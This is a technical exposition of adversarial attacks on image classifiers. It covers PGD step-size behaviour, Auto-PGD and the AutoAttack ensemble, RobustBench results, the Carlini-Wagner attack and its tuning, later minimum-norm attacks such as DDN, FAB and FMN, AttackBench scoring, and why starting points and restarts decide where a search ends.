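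A loss curve may level off because of the step size. Mądry and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy loss during 20 PGD runs on each of several images and found that it levelled off after a small number of steps. Croce and Hein later ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. With every step size, the loss levelled off below the value their adaptive method reached, so a plateau is poor evidence that a search has found even a local maximum. The number of steps is also a misleading measure of an attack's strength, because further steps add little once the loss has levelled off.

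At the largest of those settings, 2ε, a sign step carries a pixel to a face of the ball from anywhere inside it, so PGD jumps between corners. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search. This step size did much worse than smaller ones on most models, but it was the best setting on some defences that seem to make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent. The best fixed step size therefore depends on the model, and testing a new defence with one conventional value may overestimate its robustness.

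Chiang and colleagues' WITCHcraft attack randomises the step instead. At every iteration it draws a separate step size for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and 2a, so that the average is a. In the oscillation example, this breaks the cycle between 0.2 and 0.4. They tested it on networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained, and compared it with PGD at Mądry and colleagues' settings:

| Robust accuracy | PGD | WITCHcraft |
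|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 steps | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 steps | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST, 100 steps | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 500 steps | 91.91% | 91.00% |

Ten runs of 20-step PGD left accuracy at 45.21% on CIFAR-10, and WITCHcraft matched that with half as many steps. At 100 steps, the two methods differ by only about nine images in 10,000. Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning the fixed step size improved PGD on CIFAR-10, which accounts for some of the gap there. The MNIST result is stronger, since WITCHcraft beat the best PGD result in a 40-step test at every average step size they tried.

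### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size based on the search's progress. It begins with steps large enough to cross the ball and halves them when they no longer improve the objective enough. The only number the user chooses is the total number of steps N.

The first step is an ordinary PGD step with α = 2ε. After that, APGD adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. If s_k is the sign of the gradient (or the normalised gradient for ℓ2), the update is

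u = P(z_k + α s_k)

z_{k+1} = P(z_k + 0.75(u − z_k) + 0.25(z_k − z_{k−1}))

APGD reviews the step size only at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6. With N = 100, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one APGD halves α if either of two conditions holds:

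- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. For the first interval of a 100-step run, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
- APGD did not halve the step size at the previous checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles that pass the first. A search that repeats three small rises and one large fall raises the loss on 75% of its steps but makes no overall progress. Whenever APGD halves α, it also moves the search back to the best point found so far, because smaller steps make the search more local, so it should continue around the best candidate. If APGD halves α at all eight checkpoints, the final step size is ε/128.

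APGD scales its step-size schedule to the total number of steps. In Croce and Hein's tests with 25 to 1,000 steps, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first, because they kept the large steps for longer, but ended with a higher loss. APGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss than PGD with momentum at every budget. Croce and Hein also compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on the 43 ℓ∞ models from their comparison of losses, using the same number of steps and starts. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were models on which the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Average robust accuracy under APGD was 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss, about one and two points lower, respectively, than under the best single version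 of PGD.

Tests by Liu and colleagues independently support APGD. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, they compared one 500-step run of PGD with ten 50-step runs of APGD. APGD alone broke 0.73% of the images in the dataset, and PGD alone broke less than 0.03%. They also report that APGD does badly with 20 steps or fewer, but they split those steps among five runs, so each run had at most four.

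APGD adapts its step size but still depends on its starting point. In the one-number example, its first step from the unchanged input goes to δ = 1. The gradient there points out of the ball, so halving the step and returning to the best point change nothing.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from two versions of APGD and two older attacks that search in other ways. An image counts as robust only if all four fail:

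- APGD on untargeted cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
- Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), a minimum-norm attack that approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class as linear, also with nine targets and 100 steps each.
- Square Attack, a random search over square patches that sees only the model's scores and makes 5,000 queries.

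They kept all other settings the same across datasets and models, so that a defence's developers can't weaken the test by choosing bad parameters. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD with nine targets gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted runs on 35 of 36 models, by up to 12.48 percentage points. The untargeted runs were stronger on most of the MNIST models.

Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the documentation for the RobustBench leaderboard, gives a small example of the combined effect of several attacks. A defended CIFAR-10 network classified 46 of 50 test images correctly. Under a simple PGD attack, it still classified 29 of them correctly. Under APGD on cross-entropy, it classified 27 correctly. APGD on untargeted DLR, which ran only on those 27, caused the network to misclassify one more.

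In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-evaluate 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for ℓ∞ and 6 for ℓ2. They attacked the full test sets, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack found a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than reported, but the original evaluation had used 180 runs of 200 steps. Croce and Hein also re-evaluated nine results for randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each step. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy for all nine, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

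The results for individual attacks show why the ensemble needs different methods. These are robust accuracies in per cent for five of the defences:

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
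| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.60 |
| Replacement for cross-entropy training, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

On the fourth model, APGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at almost 90%, while the same search on targeted DLR reduced it to zero. On the MNIST network, Square Attack, which computes no gradients, fooled the network on about 2% more of the test images than either version of APGD. Both versions had therefore missed adversarial examples on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while APGD on cross-entropy trailed by up to 89 points, FAB by up to 59 and Square by up to 70.

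The k-winners-take-all network computes a discontinuous function, so its gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial perturbations, and FAB found no adversarial examples against it. AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50% robust accuracy was also much too high. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with ten starts and 10,000 queries, robust accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. They don't claim that AutoAttack is the strongest possible attack.

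### AutoAttack and RobustBench in 2026

*RobustBench* (2020) turned these evaluations into a public leaderboard with more than 120 entries. It ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. According to Ecosyste.ms, the leaderboard admits only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. Excluding them makes a standard attack more trustworthy, but it also means that AutoAttack's record on the leaderboard is no evidence of how well it works on them.

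AutoAttack remains the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still calls it the standard tool of the reference benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it on 1,024 validation images at several perturbation budgets. The benchmark's leaderboard seems to have slowed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected its 98 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, the newest of which dated from 2024. MeanSparse had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. At the end of 2020, the best figure in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* was 65.87%.

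The 75.28% is probably too high. Ecosyste.ms lists the same MeanSparse model at 73.10%, behind another model at 73.71%, and doesn't explain the difference. The leaderboard has separate columns for accuracy under AutoAttack and for the best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, has a copy of an earlier version of the leaderboard, with 58.63% and 58.50% in these columns for one smaller network. Ecosyste.ms lists that network at 58.50%, so its table appears to use the best known values. If so, another attack reduced MeanSparse's accuracy to more than two points below AutoAttack's result, which moved it out of first place.

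Newer attacks improve more on single runs of PGD and APGD than on the full ensemble. Liu and colleagues ran PGD, APGD and their own attack, SDM, for 500 steps each on CIFAR-10 networks trained with four defences. SDM's average success rate was 54.30%, 5.04 points higher than PGD's and 4.23 higher than APGD's. But C&W, which uses a better loss than PGD, averaged 52.47% when confined to the same ball and run for the same number of steps, only 1.83 points below SDM. PGD's step size of 2/255 was also fifty times what the 2.5ε/T rule gives for 500 steps, although SDM used the same step size. On six ImageNet networks with 100 steps per attack, SDM beat APGD by 1.24 points on average.

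SDM's main advantage over AutoAttack is speed. On one of the ImageNet networks, AutoAttack succeeded on 70.52% of images and SDM on 70.31%, but Liu and colleagues put the running time on a single graphics processor at 112 hours for AutoAttack and about 3 for SDM. When they replaced APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack, the average success rate on their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks rose by 0.41 points. The original AutoAttack had therefore missed at least a few errors on these networks, even with four attacks and nine target classes.

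## Running the C&W attack

C&W needs a constant c that weighs the loss against the size of the change, instead of the budget that PGD needs. Most of the C&W attack's running time goes into finding a good value of c.

### The ℓ2 attack

Carlini and Wagner built versions for three norms. The ℓ2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Here x′ is the changed image, t is the target label and f is the logit gap, the best of the seven objectives Carlini and Wagner compared. The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must lead the highest other logit before f stops falling. With κ = 5, f falls until the lead reaches 5. An attacker who wants the smallest change uses κ = 0, so that f stops falling as soon as the two logits tie.

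The attack doesn't optimise the pixels directly. It gives each pixel a variable w and sets x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a pixel between 0 and 1. A full attack goes as follows:

1. Choose a first value for c, such as 0.01.
2. Set w so that x′ equals the original image.
3. Compute x′ and its logits, then the gradient of the objective with respect to w.
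4. Update w with Adam.
5. If the new x′ has label t and is closer to x than any earlier success, save it.
6. Repeat lines 3–5 up to 10,000 times, stopping early if the search makes no more progress.
7. Lower c if this value produced a success and raise it if not. Once one value has failed and another has succeeded, try a value between them.
8. Go back to line 2 until the attack has tried a fixed number of values, then return the saved image.

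Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three optimisers found solutions of the same quality, but Adam was much faster. It came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time. The optimiser therefore seems to affect the speed of the search more than where it ends. Carlini and Wagner suggest escaping bad local minima by repeating the descent from random points near the image.

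An image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker still has to round the result. With κ = 0 the result lies almost on the boundary between two classes, and rounding can push it back across. Carlini and Wagner fix such cases by changing one pixel at a time to a neighbouring value, which never failed in their tests.

### Finding the constant c

If c is too small, the search stops before it reaches an error, as the one-number example shows. The true class's logit is 2, class A's is 1 + 0.8δ and class B's is −1 − 4δ, so the closest error is at δ = −0.75, where B ties with the true class. An attack that targets B minimises δ² + c · max(3 + 4δ, 0). When c is below 0.375, the minimum is at δ = −2c. The search therefore settles at −0.2 with c = 0.1 and at −0.6 with c = 0.3, and the classifier is still correct at both points. When c is 0.375 or more, the search stops at −0.75,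 because beyond that point f is flat and the distance term favours a smaller change.

(The squared distance has no slope at the original image, so any positive c gets this search moving. With the plain distance, as in the earlier argument about saturated losses, too small a c would keep it at the starting point.)

An untargeted run fails in this example for every c. At δ = 0 the highest-scoring incorrect class is A, so the search moves right and settles at δ = 0.4c, or at the edge of the allowed range if c is larger than 2.5. Both points are local minima of the penalised distance, and the classifier is correct at both.

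A large c does no harm in the targeted example because only one direction leads to class B, but an image has thousands of such directions. The gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels is 2δ + c∇f. When c is large, c∇f dominates until the label changes, so the first steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest. The distance term then pulls the image back, but only towards the nearest part of the boundary, which may be far from the closest adversarial example.

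Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. It rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but with larger changes. They therefore recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of what the same attack achieves with the best value of c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. These percentages measure only the effect of choosing c this way, not how far the attack is from the true minimum.

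No single value of c works for all images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c for MNIST digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), and that adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. Their runs searched over nine values of c, with up to 10,000 steps for each, and averaged about 54,000 gradient computations on MNIST and 21,000 on ImageNet, even with early stopping. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took more than 35 hours on one graphics processor.

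### Keeping the pixels valid

Carlini and Wagner compared the tanh substitution with two simpler ways of keeping pixels between 0 and 1. The first, which they call "projected gradient descent", takes an ordinary gradient descent step and then clips each pixel to that range. Unlike the PGD of the previous section, it does not limit the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner warn that this method can work badly with momentum, because clipping changes the point from which the optimiser takes its next step.

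In the second method, the variables can leave the range and the loss clips them, becoming f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). This creates flat regions. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.9 and a few steps take its variable to 1.3. Lowering the pixel to 0.95 might reduce f, but the classifier receives 1 for any value near 1.3, so the slope of f is zero there and can't guide the search to 0.95. The distance term can still pull the variable back, but it does not depend on f.

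These are the mean ℓ2 distances for the logit gap on MNIST, where all three methods succeeded every time:

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the loss | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Change of variables (tanh) | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the loss gave distances 12–24% larger than tanh did. Clipping after each step matched tanh on the easiest targets and gave distances about 2% smaller on the others, although Carlini and Wagner ran it with Adam, which uses momentum.

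Carlini and Wagner describe tanh as a smoothed form of clipping that keeps the search from getting stuck, but it still flattens the gradient near black and white. The derivative of x′ with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01 or 0.99, and 0.0002 for one at 0.0001. An exactly black pixel would need w = −∞, so they scale the tanh by slightly more than ½.

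Adam partly offsets this flattening because it divides each gradient entry by its recent size, so w moves at a normal speed even where the slope is tiny. The pixel still hardly changes until w has moved a long way. Inverting the substitution gives w = ½ ln(x′/(1 − x′)). If Adam moves w by 0.01 per step, a pixel needs about 20 steps to go from 0.5 to 0.6 and about 350 to go from 0.0001 to 0.1. A nearly black pixel would therefore barely change in a run of 100 steps, but a run of 10,000 steps is long enough. The small gap between tanh and clipping on MNIST, where much of each image is black, suggests that the effect was minor there.

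### The ℓ∞ and ℓ0 versions

Plain gradient descent works badly on c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ because the ℓ∞ norm penalises only the largest entry of δ. For example, if δ is (0.50, 0.49) and at each step the f term raises both entries by 0.01 while the norm term lowers the largest by 0.02, δ becomes (0.49, 0.50) and then returns to (0.50, 0.49). The search alternates between these two points and never reduces both entries together.

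Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every entry that exceeds a threshold τ:

c · f(x + δ) + Σ_i max(0, |δ_i| − τ)

With τ = 0.45, the penalty reduces both entries in the example. The attack starts at τ = 1 and multiplies τ by 0.9 each time it finds a solution with all entries below the threshold. Each search starts from the previous solution, and the attack stops when it can't get all entries below the current threshold. To set c, the attack starts with a very low value and doubles it until the search succeeds. Seventeen reductions bring τ to 0.17, which is close to the attack's mean distance of 0.16 for random targets on MNIST.

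The ℓ∞ version of the C&W attack improved little on the basic iterative method. For random targets, its mean distance was 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.19 and 0.014 for the basic iterative method. For the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, the basic iterative method found closer examples, with a mean distance of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092 for the C&W attack.

The ℓ0 norm only counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. The ℓ0 version of the attack therefore uses the ℓ2 attack to decide which pixels to leave unchanged. At first, the ℓ2 attack can change any pixel. After each run, the ℓ0 attack multiplies each pixel's change by the slope of f in that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed, and freezes the least useful pixel at its original value. The ℓ2 attack then runs again on the remaining pixels, starting from its last solution, until it fails. Choosing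 which pixel to freeze by the size of its change alone left 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

This procedure is greedy because it never releases a frozen pixel. It can end with a set it can't shrink even though a smaller, different set would work. Even so, it changed far fewer pixels than JSMA, an earlier attack that starts with an empty set and adds pixels. For random targets, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16 pixels on average on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while JSMA changed at least 45 and 58.

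### The result on defensive distillation

Defensive distillation divides the logits during training by a constant called the temperature, T. In the defence's original evaluation on MNIST, an earlier attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled networks at T = 100. The absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 on the ordinary network. All the earlier attacks failed on these networks, but each of the three C&W attacks succeeded on 100% of the images.

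Carlini and Wagner then varied the distillation temperature T from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between it and the mean ℓ2 distance of their attack. The higher temperature had made the earlier attack fail without moving the adversarial examples farther from the original images. At T = 100, distillation did increase the mean ℓ2 distance for random targets, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still a root-mean-square change of only about 0.01 per colour value.

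The loss function caused much of the earlier failure. L-BFGS worked on the distilled networks once its loss used the logit gap, and dividing the logits by T also restored its gradients. However, that division did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with a large κ and fed the resulting images to a distilled one. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, almost all such examples transferred at κ = 20. Transferring to the distilled network at the same rate required κ = 40.

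### Attacks without a search over c

Later minimum-norm attacks replace the constant with something they can adjust at every step. The decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack of Rony and colleagues keeps the perturbation at a length ε and changes ε according to the current prediction. One step is

ε ← (1 − γ)ε if x + δ is misclassified, otherwise (1 + γ)ε; then δ ← ε · (δ + αg)/‖δ + αg‖₂

where g is the gradient of cross-entropy scaled to length 1, and the attack clips the pixels afterwards. They used γ = 0.05 and reduced the step size α from 1 to 0.01 during the run. When the search crosses the boundary and comes back, ε is multiplied by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the length still shrinks slowly.

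Rony and colleagues compared DDN with C&W on 1,000 images per dataset. These are the mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks, all of which succeeded on at least 99.4% of images:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, 9 values of c, up to 10,000 steps each | 1.396 | 0.154 | 0.469 |
| C&W, 4 values of c, 25 steps each | 1.738 | 0.192 | 1.581 |
| C&W, 1 value of c, 100 steps | 1.592 | 0.173 | 0.986 |
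| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 | 0.150 | 0.383 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 0.148 | 0.362 |

With 100 steps, DDN beat both short versions of C&W on every dataset, even though Rony and colleagues had tuned C&W's settings, but not DDN's, for each dataset. The full C&W attack did slightly better than DDN on MNIST but required several hundred times as much computation. C&W's ImageNet result may understate the attack's strength, since Carlini and Wagner reported a mean perturbation size of 0.32 on the same architecture with other images.

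On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, the full C&W attack reached a mean distance of 2.08 and DDN reached 1.84. Taking the closest example for each image from these two attacks and a third, DeepFool, reduced the mean to 1.69, because no single attack had found the closest example for every image.

The FAB attack, part of AutoAttack, comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. At each step, it approximates the classifier as linear and picks the closest class boundary. It then computes d, the shortest move from the current point z to that boundary, and d₀, the shortest move from the original image x:

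z ← (1 − a)(z + ηd) + a(x + ηd₀)

The weight a, at most 0.1 in most of the reported tests, pulls the search towards the original image x, and η = 1.05 makes the search overshoot slightly so that it crosses the boundary. After each success, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to x and continues. It has no step size, and multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't affect it.

In the one-number example, FAB finds the error when started from the unchanged input. Under the linear approximation, the boundary with A is at a distance of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the boundary with B is at 3/4 = 0.75. FAB therefore moves left, to about −0.79, and its final refinement returns −0.75. DDN follows the cross-entropy gradient to the right and stays at δ = 1.

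Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five ℓ2 budgets each. It averaged 45.09% under C&W and 36.41% under FAB with ten starts. FAB took less computing time even with its extra starts, needing 161 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images while C&W needed 944. In one case C&W was 65.4 points behind the best attack, so a few large failures may account for much of the average gap.

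The fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack of Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, works for all four norms. It alternates between two steps, as *HO-FMN* (2024) sets out:

shrink ε while x + δ is misclassified; then move δ towards the adversarial region and project it onto the ball of radius ε

The attack starts with δ = 0 and ε = ∞, so ε does not limit its first steps. Pintor reports that it finds smaller perturbations and converges faster than existing attacks for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but that its results for ℓ2 are only comparable.

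### AttackBench and equal query budgets

These comparisons come from the developers of the newer attacks, and each used a different budget. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks with at most 2,000 queries per image. Each forward and each backward pass counted as one query, so a simple attack could take about 1,000 steps, while C&W had to fit its whole search over c into the same limit. Jérôme Rony and Maura Pintor, who co-wrote *AttackBench*, had also developed DDN and FMN.

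AttackBench scores an attack against the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. It plots robust accuracy against ε for the attack and for this combined best result, up to the budget ε₀ at which the combined result reaches zero. If ρ is the accuracy on unchanged images, the score is

(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve)

Suppose a classifier labels two images correctly, and the smallest known distances are 0.4 and 1.0. Then ε₀ = 1, and the area under the best curve is the mean distance, 0.7. An attack that finds distances of 0.6 and 1.0 has an area of 0.8 and scores (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.7), or 67%. A score of 100% means only that no other tested attack did better.

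These are the ℓ2 scores in per cent on five CIFAR-10 networks, using Foolbox's implementation of DDN and AdvLib's implementations of the others:

| Network | C&W | DDN | FAB | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 97.5 |
| Certified defence | 58.2 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 81.3 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 93.7 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.0 | 83.2 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
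| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 94.4 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| Mean | 81.8 | 92.9 | 75.4 | 90.8 |

DDN led the overall ℓ2 ranking and FMN came fifth. FAB's low mean is due entirely to k-winners-take-all, the discontinuous network on which it had also failed within AutoAttack. On the other four networks it averaged 94.0%, just behind DDN and ahead of FMN. C&W nearly matched the others on the undefended network but did much worse than they did on two of the defended ones.

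APGD tied with DDN at 92.9%. Because APGD is a fixed-budget attack, Cinà and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε, using bisection to narrow down the smallest one that worked. A good fixed-budget attack can therefore solve the minimum-norm problem about as well as a specialised method, at least for ℓ2.

C&W's place in the ranking depends partly on the implementation and the query limit. On the confidence-calibrated network, implementations from five libraries scored between 44.8% and 95.2%, although each changed the label of at least 99% of the images. The limit of 2,000 queries is also a small fraction of what C&W normally uses, so the ranking doesn't show how it would compare after a full run.

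Some of the low scores look wrong. One implementation of APGD made a single forward query per image and no backward queries on the undefended network. It scored 66.2%, although only 5.2% of the images counted as successes. The formula should give a score of zero to an attack that finds no adversarial examples. The implementations in the table above are less exposed to this problem because they changed the label of at least 88% of the images on every network.

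C&W's ℓ∞ version was among the five worst ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, with a mean score of 62.5%, compared with 97.6% for targeted APGD. On the confidence-calibrated network, AdvLib's implementation changed the predicted label of every image but scored only 0.6%, so its perturbations were far larger than necessary.

None of the attacks scored 100% on average for any norm, which suggests combining several. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses AttackBench's score to choose groups of minimum-norm attacks for three query budgets. In its own tests, these groups matched or beat AutoAttack on most models at each budget, and their advantage generally grew with the number of queries.

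## Why the starting point decides where the search ends

In the three-class example from the first section, an attacker could recover from a failed search by targeting class B, but a classifier with two classes has no other wrong class to target. Switching between cross-entropy and the margin loss doesn't help either. If g is the wrong class's logit minus the true class's, cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(g)), which increases with g, so the gradients of both losses point in the same direction. The result then depends on the starting point and the step size.

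### A worked example

Suppose the attacker can change one input number by δ, where δ is between −1 and 1, and a small ReLU network computes

g(δ) = −0.2 − 0.5(δ + 1) + 2.5 · max(0, δ − 0.2) − 3 · max(0, δ − 0.7)

The classifier errs when g is positive. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from a trained network.

| δ | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
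| g | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

The function g falls slowly until 0.2, rises steeply to a peak at 0.7, and falls again. The classifier makes errors only between 0.6 and 0.9. The function has two local maxima, one at the peak and one at the left end, where the classifier is correct.

PGD from the unchanged input fails with any step size. The slope at δ = 0 is −0.5, so the search moves left and ends at −1. The loss rises from −0.7 to −0.2 and then levels off, so the loss curve looks like that of a successful search. Starting from 0.25 with steps of 0.1, the search passes through 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 and finds an error at 0.65, where g is 0.1. Starting from 0.5 with steps of 0.5, it jumps over the errors to 1, where the slope is negative, returns to 0.5, and alternates between these two points forever.

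C&W has the same problem. It minimises δ² + c · max(−g, 0), and at δ = 0 both the penalty and the total decrease as δ becomes negative. The search settles at −c/4, or at −1 once c exceeds 4, and the classifier is correct at all of these points. So no value of c produces an error when the search starts from the unchanged input. A search that starts at δ = 0.5 settles at 0.55 when c is 0.55, where the classifier is still correct. Once c reaches 0.6, the search settles at 0.6, which is the boundary of the error region and the true minimum distance.

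Cycles like the one between 0.5 and 1 are common on real images. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), Doldo, Everett and colleagues found that PGD with fixed steps often returns to a perturbation it has already visited. Because the next step depends only on the current point, the search then repeats the same loop. They store a hash of each perturbation and stop at the first repeat, which gives the same result as a full run with up to 96% less computation, depending on the model.

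Doldo and colleagues describe cycling as typical of images that have no adversarial perturbation in the ball, but in the worked example the search cycles on an input that does have one. Cycling is a good reason to abandon that combination of starting point and step size, but it is not evidence that the ball contains no adversarial perturbation.

### Basins and restarts

With small steps, every starting point above 0.2 leads to the peak and every starting point below 0.2 leads to −1. The peak's basin therefore has length 0.8 in an interval of length 2, so a search from a uniformly random point has a 40% chance of success. Picking a random point without taking any steps would find an error only 15% of the time. C&W has the same two basins once c is at least 0.6.

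A basin depends on the search method as well as the loss surface. With steps of 0.5, the search succeeds only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.4, where the first step lands on an error, or between 0.6 and 0.9, where the starting point is already an error. These ranges make up 25% of the interval.

If a single run succeeds with probability p, then R runs from independent random starting points succeed at least once with probability

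1 − (1 − p)^R

If each independent run succeeds with probability p = 0.4, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% with two runs, 92% with five and 99.4% with ten. When p is small, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p runs.

The number of runs needed can grow very quickly with the number of pixels. Suppose an image has ten independent pixels like this one, and the classifier errs only if all ten reach the peak. All ten must then start in the right basin, which happens with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. A 95% chance of success would take about 28,600 runs. But more pixels don't always make the search harder. If any three of the ten were enough, a single run would succeed 83% of the time.

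The formula applies to one image, and using an average p for a whole dataset overstates how well restarts work. Suppose half of the vulnerable images have p = 0.79 and the other half have p = 0.01. The average is again 40%, but five runs break only 52% of the images, because they break almost all of the first half and 5% of the second. The images that survive several restarts are mostly those with small basins, so each further restart breaks fewer new images. An attacker can also try to raise p by choosing starting points that are better than uniformly random ones.

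### Mądry and colleagues' landscape study

In their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Besides plotting 20 runs per image, they took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image until the loss levelled off. They did this for ordinary networks and networks they had adversarially trained.

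For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. The final points were far apart, with ℓ2 distances close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball and angles close to 90° between the perturbations. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a search that relied on that gradient alone would not have found them.

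Mądry and colleagues compare this with the common belief that the loss in neural network training has many local minima of similar quality. They conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly better maxima than PGD does, so they call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If the conjecture holds, a network trained to resist PGD should also resist other gradient attacks. They liken this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power.

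Even if the conjecture holds, PGD may miss the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues state that isolated maxima with much higher losses could exist, although their restarts suggest that first-order methods would struggle to find them. Exact solvers can check whether such maxima exist for networks small enough for them to handle.

### What clustered losses leave open

If a basin contains a share p of the starting points, the restart formula gives a probability of (1 − p)^100,000 that all 100,000 runs miss it. This is less than 5% when p is above 0.003%, so the experiment makes basins of outlying maxima larger than this unlikely on the ten images tested. The runs could easily have missed a smaller basin. If twenty pixels from the worked example all had to start well, the basin would contain about one starting point in 90 million, and all the runs would miss it with probability 99.9%.

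Clustering can also be a side effect of having many pixels. Suppose an image has 784 independent pixels like the one in the worked example, and the classifier errs when the average of their g values is positive. Sign steps move each pixel separately, so each pixel ends at the peak with probability 0.4 and at −1 otherwise. The final average is about −0.04 in every run, with a standard deviation of only 0.007, because random differences between pixels average out.

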